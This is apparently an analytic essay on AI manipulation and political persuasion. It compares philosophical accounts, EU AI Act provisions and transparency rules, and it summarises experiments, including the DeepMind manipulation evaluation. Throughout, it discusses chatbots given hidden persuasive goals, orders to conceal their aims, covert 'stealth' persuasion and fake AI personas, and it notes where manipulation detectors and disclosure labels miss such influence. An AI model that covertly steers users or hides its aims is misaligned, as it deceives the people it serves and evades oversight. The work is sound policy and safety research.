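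Sunstein's definition can cover all three. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, which sums up his book, he includes hiding crucial information among the things manipulators do, which describes the omission about the ten accidents. His definition is also the most natural one for volume, since a flood of claims leaves the voter no room to deliberate. But it doesn't tell us how many claims are too many, and a long government report contains more than forty.

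The hidden-influence account depends much more on who is speaking than on what is said. In Version 1 the voter knows that an advocacy group is trying to win her support, so she can easily guess that it has chosen its facts to favor the bill. On this account the selection probably isn't manipulation, even if it fools her. In the three concealed versions she can't easily discover the aim, so even a completely fair argument would be part of a manipulative campaign. The account is too lenient about Version 1, but it explains what is wrong with Version 3 when all its facts are correct, which Noggle's account has trouble doing.

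We can use Noggle's account to judge the argument and the hidden-influence account to judge the way it reaches the voter. But Noggle's account needs a restriction in politics. Supporters of the bill think that opposing it is a mistake, so they could conclude that only their opponents manipulate anyone. To pass the mirror test, the account must count only mistakes that both sides would recognise if someone pointed them out, such as an invented accident or a misreading of what the bill covers.

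Most accounts of manipulation assume a manipulator with a purpose, but an AI system may not intend anything. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use a method without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the person they influence. Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that fits this description. They trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. The procedure did not favour true replies over false ones. In the open models they trained this way, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

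On Klenk's view, a group that ran its campaign chatbot like this would be manipulating voters even when the winning reply happened to be true, and so would the trade association. Much ordinary advertising would count as manipulation too. Some people will think this makes the view too strict, but its practical advantage is that an inspector could examine how a company trained its model without guessing anyone's state of mind.

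### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act turns manipulation into a legal offence. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), which translates the article into formal logic, reproduces its wording. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
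2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is close to Sunstein's definition because it concerns the ability to decide, not the truth of any particular statement. But the Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) finds the same gap in all the EU laws that deal with dark patterns, designs that trick users of websites and apps.

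Subliminal techniques are unlikely to matter for chatbots. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that people read a chatbot's messages consciously, so it would be hard to prove that one had influenced them subliminally. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the chatbot's techniques were manipulative or deceptive.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the article misses output that is accurate but misleading. The paper partly overstates the problem by treating subliminal techniques as a requirement. The article lists them as one of two alternatives, and its wording does not exclude deceptive techniques that use only true statements. The paper's argument about harm is stronger, because the European Commission's guidelines explain significant harm in terms of serious effects on people's physical or mental health or their financial and economic interests.

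This suits some uses of AI better than others. *Reaching the last mile* (2026), a study of chatbots that support patients, concludes that a chatbot may encourage patients to follow their prescribed treatment if it does so openly and respects their autonomy. A chatbot that exploits a patient's illness to impair her decisions could be illegal. We can usually tell whether a patient has come to harm.

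The harm condition works badly for the licensing campaign. Version 4, the network of fake people, plainly uses deceptive techniques, and its operator wants voters to decide differently. But supporting a bill doesn't damage a voter's health or savings. A court might look at the harm that the law would do to other people, such as engineers who lose their jobs, but it would then have to decide whether the bill is a good one. The same fake people would be legal if they promoted a good law and illegal if they promoted a bad one, which is just what the mirror test forbids. A rule for political persuasion would need to treat the loss of an informed vote as a harm in its own right. (The Act's separate duties of disclosure don't depend on harm.)

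### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study of 10,101 people that Kachra and Hawkins co-wrote. It presents a test for manipulation and applies it to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. It does "outcome harm" only if it changes what she thinks or does, to her disadvantage, and the test doesn't wait for that to happen.

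To measure process harm, they used an AI judge to go through conversations about public policy and count eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform, and false urgency. To estimate outcome harm, they compared people who had talked with the model to people who had read information cards. They recorded changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition or give up part of their payment for a cause.

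The model's secret goal in every conversation was to win the participant over to one side. In one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, and it did so in 30.3 percent of its responses. In another, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but cues still appeared in 8.8 percent of its responses. On public policy, both groups changed their views more than participants who read the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups despite the gap in manipulative cues.

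In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 conversations about everyday problems, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive. They found a similar gap, in that scores from four existing methods for spotting manipulation or judging persuasion didn't track how far people's beliefs moved.

Neither finding makes the cues harmless, since even a failed attempt at manipulation is disrespectful. But the findings show that a low count of cues is poor evidence that a model has little influence, so Akbulut and colleagues are right to measure the two separately.

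A larger gap in their list of cues is that it covers emotional pressure and attempts to make people doubt themselves, but not selective use of information. Every participant received one-sided information, including those who read the cards, because the researchers chose cards that favoured one side. One-sidedness was therefore part of the baseline against which they measured the model's influence. This was a sensible way to find out what a chatbot adds to one-sided cards, but it means that the test can't detect the effect of selective information, which still worked when Costello and colleagues told their AI to be accurate.

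The group in which the model had a secret goal and orders not to deceive is a small-scale imitation of Version 3. About 91 percent of the model's responses in that group contained none of the eight cues, but every conversation in it was manipulative by the hidden-influence account. Akbulut and colleagues' own definition of rational persuasion also requires "transparent goals", so the cues capture only part of what their definition rules out.

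A developer could narrow the gap by testing directly for selective use of facts. It could ask informed supporters and opponents of the licensing bill to list the facts that any fair answer must mention, keep those that both sides accept as true and relevant, and count how many its assistant leaves out. An assistant that regularly omitted facts inconvenient to one side would fail, even if its answers were calm and accurate. The test would suit Version 1 less well, because a campaign chatbot may openly argue for one side, but it could still catch omissions that mislead voters about what the bill does.

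## What transparency requires of a nudge and of an AI persuader

Nobody can check an assistant for missing facts without seeing what it tells people. Sunstein's bill of rights for nudging includes transparency, but the word covers several different demands. An employer that enrols new staff in a pension plan by default could be transparent in any of these ways:

- It would be willing to defend the default if anyone asked about it.
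- It announces that it uses defaults to influence its staff.
- It hands out a form on which a careful reader can spot the default.
- It makes sure that ordinary employees realise what it is doing and why.

An employer that is merely willing to defend the default may never have told anyone about it.

### The publicity principle

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse what John Rawls called the publicity principle, which rules out any policy that a government couldn't or wouldn't justify openly to the people it affects. They argue that a government with a policy it couldn't defend in public risks embarrassment when the policy comes out. More importantly, they say, such a government disrespects its citizens by treating them as tools, much as a liar does. They recommend the principle for the private sector too, so it would apply to an advocacy group or an AI developer.

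Pension defaults and graphic warnings on cigarette packets easily pass this test. Subliminal messages are harder to judge, because a government might be willing to defend flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television. Thaler and Sunstein asked whether announcing such messages in advance would be enough, and thought not, because this kind of manipulation is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, point out that this answer relies on a stronger requirement than the publicity principle, since a policy can be invisible even if its author would happily defend it.

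The principle also does little to restrain sincere people. Suppose the director of the group behind the licensing bill believes that unlicensed AI could kill millions. She approves Version 3, the assistant that secretly argues for the bill, and would be proud to defend it on television once the bill has passed. She seems to satisfy the principle. Hansen and Jespersen similarly object that a government can be willing to defend a policy if necessary and still be straightforwardly paternalistic.

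A promising requirement is that she defend the assistant to its users while it is running, when they can still do something about it. She can't do that without giving away the secret. Requiring only that the people it influenced could accept her defence is less promising, because she will predict that they would accept it once they understood the danger, and the director of the trade association will predict the same about his own hidden assistant.

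This stricter rule still allows some kinds of secrecy. A restaurant inspector doesn't announce her visits, but the city can openly defend surprise visits in general, and every restaurant knows that one may come. The director could try the same thing by announcing that some assistants secretly argue for good laws. She would then be like a government that announces its use of subliminal messages, and Thaler and Sunstein's answer would apply to her too. Their point about respect also counts against her, since people who lie for a good cause are often sincere about the cause.

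### Type and token transparency

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government shows type transparency if it says what kinds of psychological influence it will use, and token transparency if people can detect each use. He imagines a government that wants to reduce obesity and splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice them. It could announce that it does this, just as it could announce that it rearranges cafeterias, so type transparency doesn't explain why the pictures seem worse. The pictures lack token transparency because viewers can't detect them without special equipment, whereas cafeteria customers can see how the food is arranged.

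Bovens requires only that a watchful person could identify the intention behind a nudge and blow the whistle if the government went too far. He doesn't ask for a sign explaining why the salad comes first, because he thinks nudges "work best in the dark" and a notice for each one would weaken them. A pension default meets his requirement if the form shows the default, and a graphic warning almost certainly does.

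Bovens's reason is partly political. A majority may give its government a mandate to nudge, but people who didn't want to be nudged should be able to protect themselves. If voters approved subliminal pictures, they would have to trust the government not to add advertisements for itself before the next election. Experts with the right equipment could monitor the broadcasts, but Bovens thinks it important that ordinary citizens can also choose to be watchful.

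### Hansen and Jespersen's grid

Hansen and Jespersen ask more of the nudger. They call a nudge transparent if the people it affects could reasonably be expected to recognise its aim and method as a result of being nudged. They also distinguish nudges that prompt people to reflect from nudges that only change automatic behaviour. Together, the two distinctions give four types of nudge, and Hansen and Jespersen attach different conditions to each.

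| | People can recognise the aim and method | People can't |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reflection | Disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. Generally acceptable. | A surgeon's choice of how to frame a risk. Avoid it unless the person explicitly agrees each time. |
| Changes automatic behaviour | A printer that prints on both sides by default. Acceptable if the planner would defend it publicly and people can easily complain. | Smaller plates in a cafeteria. Tell people about it actively, and if possible get their general consent. |

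Some nudges that pass Bovens's test fail this one. Bovens thinks a rearranged cafeteria passes, because a watchful customer could work out what the manager is doing. Hansen and Jespersen count it as non-transparent, because most customers will never wonder why the salad comes first. Unlike Bovens's test, theirs also protects people who aren't already suspicious.

Subliminal cues go in the same cell as the surgeon's framing. Automatic pension enrolment could go in either cell of the bottom row, because the employer can make it transparent by telling employees about it clearly. Hansen and Jespersen think that few people consider the default for organ donation, whereas people soon notice that a printer uses both sides of the paper. An employee who gets a clear letter and sees the deduction on her payslip is like the printer user. If the only notice is on page nine of a benefits booklet, she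 is more like the organ donor.

Hansen and Jespersen judge hidden nudges most harshly when the nudges prompt reflection, even though reflection is what critics of nudging usually want. Their reason is responsibility. Someone who eats less from a smaller plate hasn't really decided anything. A patient who hears only the survival rate does make a decision, and she and everyone else will hold her responsible for it, although the surgeon steered her. They find hardly any acceptable use for such nudges without individual consent. One possible exception is getting people to comply with important laws that the public has already made democratically, where breaking them could directly harm others.

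### Transparency in the licensing campaign

The three tests give these results for the four versions of the campaign:

| Version | Would the group defend it publicly? | Could a watchful voter detect it? | Would an ordinary voter recognise its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open campaign chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Chatbot that hides its aim | Perhaps | Probably | Often not |
| 3. Assistant that secretly argues for the bill | Perhaps | Only with great effort | No |
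| 4. Network of fake people | Perhaps | Rarely | No |

The answers about public defence depend on how strongly the group's leaders believe in their cause, so we learn little about the concealed versions from that test. Any version could also become type-transparent if the group published a general statement about its methods. For Version 3, the group might state in the terms of service that the assistant "may support policies that promote safe AI". A user who read this still couldn't tell which of the assistant's sentences were there because of the policy.

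A watchful voter could probably tell that the chatbot in Version 2 favors the bill, because it answers every objection and never raises one of its own. The persuasion in Version 3 is harder to detect. None of its messages are subliminal, since every word is on the screen, but the reason for choosing those words is hidden. To discover it, a user would have to ask about many other laws and compare the answers, which she has no reason to do. In Version 4, a single well-written post may contain nothing to show that its author doesn't exist.

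Versions 2 and 3 belong in the cell that Hansen and Jespersen judge most severely. A voter who talks to either chatbot does think about the bill, but she may later defend her position to friends as her own considered view without knowing that somebody chose what she would consider. The exception for democratically made laws doesn't help the group, because the bill isn't a law yet and the campaign is trying to influence the democratic decision on it.

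### How could anyone inspect a conversation?

Every new employee sees the same default on the pension form, so a journalist who obtains the form can check what all of them were shown, and one employee who notices a problem can warn the others. A chatbot, however, writes something different for each person. Even the open chatbot in Version 1 might assure a shop owner that the bill will be enforced lightly and a worried parent that it will be enforced strictly. Both know who the sponsor is and what it wants, but neither can discover the contradiction from their own conversation, even though they can read every word of it. Publishing the campaign's policy wouldn't reveal the contradiction either.

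The sponsor could state its aim within the conversation, which would turn Version 2 into Version 1, at least if the statement is true. A notice can also explain the method. *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (Behavioural Public Policy Blog, 2026) describes a restaurant menu experiment in which researchers separately disclosed that they were influencing diners, what they wanted diners to choose, and how the menu's design worked.

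Publishing the chatbot's instructions would go further, because voters could see what the sponsor told it to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that a notice quoting a persuasive chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half. But instructions don't determine what the chatbot says to each voter. A developer could also train a model to favour the bill and then publish instructions that don't mention the bill.

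Only the logs contain the actual messages. Auditors with access to them could check whether the chatbot made incompatible promises to different groups and whether its facts were right. But this access threatens privacy, since people tell AI systems about their illnesses and debts. The problem seems manageable for a campaign chatbot, because it can tell voters at the start that an auditor may read the conversation, and anyone who minds can leave. Giving auditors unrestricted access to the logs of a general-purpose assistant would be much worse. They could instead pose as many kinds of user and ask the assistant about the bill, although they might miss a bias that appears only after months of conversation with one person.

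Bovens would probably object that auditors are experts with special equipment, and that citizens should be able to watch for themselves. The sponsor could partly answer this objection by publishing a searchable sample of the campaign chatbot's messages, with personal details removed, so the shop owner could look up what it tells parents. All these measures pass the mirror test, because the trade association would have to follow them too.

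### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

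Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty requires a clear notice by the time of the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions doesn't count. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks about its nature. A general announcement is therefore not enough, and each user has to learn in context that the other party isn't human. But the article requires only this identity disclosure, not intent disclosure, which would mean telling users what the system is trying to make them think.

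Article 50 therefore catches Version 4 but lets the other concealed versions through. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves, so the fake people would be unlawful as soon as they started talking to voters. Version 2 can comply by opening with "You are talking to an AI" and then hide its aim as before. Version 3 hardly has to change, because its users already know that it is an AI. (The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques might cover these versions, but only if they cause significant harm.)

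Article 50 also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has properly reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission says that the responsible party's name and contact details should be easy to find, so the operator of Version 4 could hardly use the exemption without revealing who it is. The labelling duty doesn't apply to Version 3 because, on the Commission's reading, an answer that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked isn't "published". The same paragraph about the licensing bill would need a label if a website posted it without human review.

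One passage in the guidelines goes beyond identity and requires AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose the person they are acting for. If this covered Version 2, voters would learn the sponsor's name and could easily guess the rest. The disclosure would be even more revealing for Version 3, whose users naturally suppose that their assistant is working for them. But it is unclear whether a chatbot that only talks about a bill counts as an agent, and the Court of Justice may read the article more narrowly than the Commission does.

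EU Regulation 2024/900 already requires something closer to intent disclosure, but only for advertisements. A political advertisement must carry a label saying that it is one and naming its sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also tell them the main criteria and logic it used to select them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, and propose extending its reasoning to them. At present, a banner inviting voters to try the group's chatbot might have to name the sponsor, but the chatbot would not have to do so in the half-hour conversation that follows.

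The same reasoning would require the licensing campaign's chatbot to disclose who is paying, that it is trying to win the voter's support for the bill, and which facts about her affect its choice of arguments. The shop owner would learn that she was hearing about light enforcement because the chatbot had data showing she owned a shop. She still wouldn't know what it had told the parent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also recognise that a sponsor can lie in its disclosures, so they want the duty to disclose to be binding and open to audit.

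### AI companies' own rules

Some AI companies have written rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes something very like a publicity test. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tell its models not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting relevant facts.

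Anthropic's test improves on the original publicity principle by applying to each conversation and not just to a general policy, but it is open to the same objection. A model whose training had led it to believe that the licensing bill would save lives might be comfortable disclosing that it had argued for the bill, just as the group's director would be. OpenAI's rule is easier for outsiders to check, because they can ask a model about the bill and count the facts it leaves out, without needing to know what it would be comfortable disclosing.

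Because both documents are public, users and journalists can compare a model's answers with what its developer promised. This provides type transparency, which is useful, but it doesn't show what the model said to a particular voter. Each company also wrote its own rules and can change them, even though a law on licences would apply to it.

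## Experiments on disclosed and hidden influence

Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". If AI persuasion does too, the group behind the licensing campaign will lose votes by being open about its methods, and its director will be tempted to hide them. Researchers have tested whether disclosure weakens an influence by telling some people about it and not others, first with nudges and more recently with chatbots.

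### Telling people about a nudge

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive with a default answer. An advance directive records which treatments someone wants if she becomes too ill to speak for herself. Some people learned about the default before they chose, while others learned afterwards and could then revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

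Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) found much the same with consumers in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*. Disclosing a default did little to weaken its effect, and asking people to state their own preferences weakened it more. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which a default amount raised contributions to cutting carbon emissions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly change the effect.

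The restaurant menu experiment that Robin Cuypers describes on the Behavioural Public Policy Blog also measured how free people felt. Its 1,916 participants chose a dish from an imaginary menu. For most of them, the menu drew attention to the sustainable dishes with a frame, a "chef's choice" tag and sustainability scores. Some of these people also read a notice, which came in four versions:

- The menu uses behavioural insights to influence your choice.
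- It does so to promote sustainable dishes.
- It does so by means of the frame, the tag and the scores.
- All of this information together.

The nudge led more people to choose a sustainable dish and made them feel slightly less autonomous. None of the notices significantly changed either result. Cuypers adds that earlier studies of transparency also found little or no effect.

So Bovens seems to have been wrong about defaults and highlighted dishes, at least when the choice is hypothetical or the stakes are low. But a nudge that still works when disclosed isn't necessarily respectful. People may follow a disclosed default because they think it sensible, or because they can't correct for its influence even when they know about it. Steffel and colleagues' result suggests that some consumers couldn't correct for it, because people who agreed with the default would have had little reason to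 change their choice after spelling out their preferences.

The advance directive result is troubling for the same reason. Saghai thought that some end-of-life choices should be as free as possible from other people's control, yet people making such a choice still followed the default after the researchers had pointed it out.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether AI still persuades people after disclosure. In July 2026, they asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated it again. All of them learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.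 They used the same chatbot for everyone and varied only the notice on the screen.

| Notice | People | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label, which follows the approach of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, had practically no effect. Of the participants who saw it, 98 percent remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. In every group, 98 or 99 percent of people knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

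Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a label may do more in a social media feed, where people often can't tell who wrote a post. A label could therefore still help against Version 4, the network of fake people, though it might not make the posts less persuasive. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. This fits Tomaino's finding that people argue less with a machine. An operator of fake accounts might gain an audience by posing as human but lose some persuasive force.

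Disclosing the aim cut the effect roughly in half. Compared with people who saw no notice, participants who saw this notice argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative (by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale) and felt less warmly toward the chatbot. They weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages. The estimated reduction appeared for all 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate toward the average.

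People who saw the notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, in both cases by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label alone had no such effect. The campaign used the same chatbot in the same way with everyone, so it lost approval only because people knew more about it. This gives sponsors another reason not to volunteer the information.

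Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. They picked policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and tested one model with one style of persuasion. People might get used to such notices and stop reacting to them. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas real voters could read the notice and leave. The ratings may also overstate the notice's effect, because people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may hold down their second rating to show that it failed, even if it persuaded them.

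The notice also combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal. Version 1 of the licensing campaign has no such order, and its chatbot announces its own aim. Someone who reads that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose has an extra reason to distrust it, so an openly partisan chatbot might lose less than half its effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues detected no loss of effect from announcing the intent of an AI that argued against conspiracy theories.

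*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) offers a little evidence about disclosing the method by itself. In its experiment, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked with a chatbot that opposed their views and could adapt to their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot more persuasive when it adapted secretly, and this advantage shrank once they knew about the sensing. But every participant learned about it before the third of four conversations, so the advantage may have shrunk because they had grown used to the chatbot or tired of it.

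### Do warnings make people more discerning?

When a disclosure notice halves a campaign's effect, whether voters are better off depends on what they stopped believing, though the campaign's critics will welcome the change either way. A juror who knows that a lawyer works for the defence should give less weight to the lawyer's selection of facts, but she shouldn't ignore the facts. A good notice would have a similar effect on voters.

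*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a much vaguer notice also works. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with an AI that tried to shift their political views. Some first read a warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, and some also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue for.

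Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, though this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People's trust in generative AI in general didn't fall significantly.

Naming the AI's side made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and the warning that also named the AI's side reduced it by 3.5. This makes sense, because readers can tell which side an AI is on after a message or two. They may not realise, until someone reminds them, that an AI can favour a side and present facts selected to support it. If so, a few lines of general education might protect voters about as well as a detailed notice on every chatbot, and would also protect them from chatbots whose sponsors refuse to disclose anything. But participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and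 voters might not remember a school lesson or a bus poster when they ask an assistant about a bill.

Warnings can also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

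The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. Of the people who saw no warning, 34 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who read the stronger one. People who read the warning still engaged with the chatbot, and they wrote and argued more.

Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned toward the Republicans, and Republicans read that it leaned toward the Democrats. The warning worked on both groups, though both versions can hardly have been true. A warning therefore doesn't have to be accurate to work. The trade association could weaken an honest chatbot that supports the licensing bill by telling people that the political party they oppose built it, and the advocacy group could do the same to an honest chatbot that opposes the bill.

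Neither team compared a warning's effect on good and bad arguments about the same issue. A warning that weakened misleading arguments much more than sound ones would help voters to judge, while one that weakened both equally would only make them more stubborn. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

### Telling a chatbot to hide what it is doing

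Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, changed both what people knew about a chatbot, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, and how it behaved. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers use either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models to choose one book from a real catalogue, which they would receive after the study. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored.

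| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| A search page put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot had orders to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot had orders to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

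The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. About 20 percent of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as about 12 points. So it is safer to conclude that the labels failed to stop most of the persuasion than that they did nothing.

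Telling the chatbot to hide that it was selling lowered the share of sponsored books by 20.5 points, apparently because it then couldn't praise a book very strongly. Even so, the subtle chatbot nearly doubled the share compared with the search page, and only 15 percent of the people who used it noticed any bias.

The persuasive chatbots moved people toward sponsored books that had been picked at random, and so were no better for readers on average than the others. Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the sponsorship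 labels all along, so some of them had probably not taken in what the labels meant.

A label on a book and a notice about a political chatbot may work differently because people have more to defend in politics than when browsing for a free novel, where they have no position for the chatbot to attack. A sponsored novel may also still be a good read. The notices differed in content too. Shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote certain products, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's instructions for winning them over. The experiments don't show which difference matters more.

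### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A voter who opens the chatbot in Version 2 at least knows she is reading about the bill, while the assistant in Version 3 inserts its arguments into conversations she began for other reasons. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something very close to Version 3.

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

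Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

Kalla's result suggests that Version 3 is much weaker than its users' trust in the assistant implied. One likely reason is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so there were few chances to persuade them. Another is that the chatbot's influence had to go unnoticed, like the subtle bookseller's, so it couldn't put twenty facts about trade into an answer about soup.

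If a lack of opportunities was the main reason, the result may not apply to the licensing bill, because users might ask their assistants about it every week during a public fight over it. The timing also favoured the overt conversation, because its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an argument from the first week.

Kalla assigned people to the overt conversation instead of letting them choose it. If participants had chosen, those who agreed to talk would probably have been more curious about the policy or more willing to change their minds, and nobody could have separated the effect of the conversation from those differences. Outside an experiment, though, people can decline the conversation, so no campaign has an audience like the one assignment creates. Kalla therefore concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy.

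Suppose the advocacy group could either put hidden arguments into an assistant that every voter uses, or invite every voter to an overt conversation with a chatbot. By Kalla's figures, the overt conversations would shift average opinion as much as the hidden arguments if just under one in ten voters accepted. If clearly disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the conversations' effect, nearly one in five would have to accept.

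Real campaigns may do far worse. In the text message campaign that Tadepalli described, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Even if every reply had led to a full conversation with the effect Kalla measured, their average opinion would have moved by about 0.006 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the stealth effect. The overt conversation moved each participant much more, but hidden arguments could still move more voters in total.

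This calculation favors Version 3, since no assistant reaches every voter and the stealth effect may be zero. It also assumes that volunteers respond like people a researcher assigned. A better experiment would randomly assign the invitation and measure everyone who received it, including those who ignored it. That would show what an open campaign can achieve when voters are free to ignore it.

### Does persuasion need secrecy?

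Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot raised support by 6.3 points even when participants could see its aim and instructions, though it was twice as effective without the notice. An open campaign can therefore work on people who agree to talk, so the director of the advocacy group couldn't defend a hidden one by saying otherwise.

The participants who saw no notice are the closest match to the voters in Version 2, but they knew that a campaign was behind the chat, and a voter in Version 2 may not. Concealment might therefore increase persuasion in Version 2 even more than the experiment suggests. It does so by keeping voters from allowing for one-sided selection, which is hard to defend to those voters. A director who admitted that they would have believed only half as much had they known what the campaign was doing would give them a reason to reconsider what they believed.

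In Version 3, the group uses secrecy instead to reach people who would never have opened a campaign chatbot. The evidence from Kalla and from the bookshop suggests that secrecy also weakens the group's arguments, so it would reach more people but lose most of the persuasive effect of arguing openly. It would also need the cooperation of a company with a popular assistant, whose users would have good reason to leave if they found out.

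Covert campaigns run a real risk of discovery. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the covert AI accounts from the Zurich experiment on Reddit, which the researchers abandoned after an ethical backlash. A campaign that drew the same reaction shortly before a vote could damage the bill it was meant to help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr leave open how far people's anger at a campaign's methods spreads to its cause, so the size of the damage is unknown.

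People can also object to influence that is disclosed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain how they would feel about a campaign contacting them on an issue they cared about. The contact would come from a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade. People in both countries thought openly persuasive contact was less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy than informative contact, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They also rated contact from a chatbot worse than contact from a human on all three measures.

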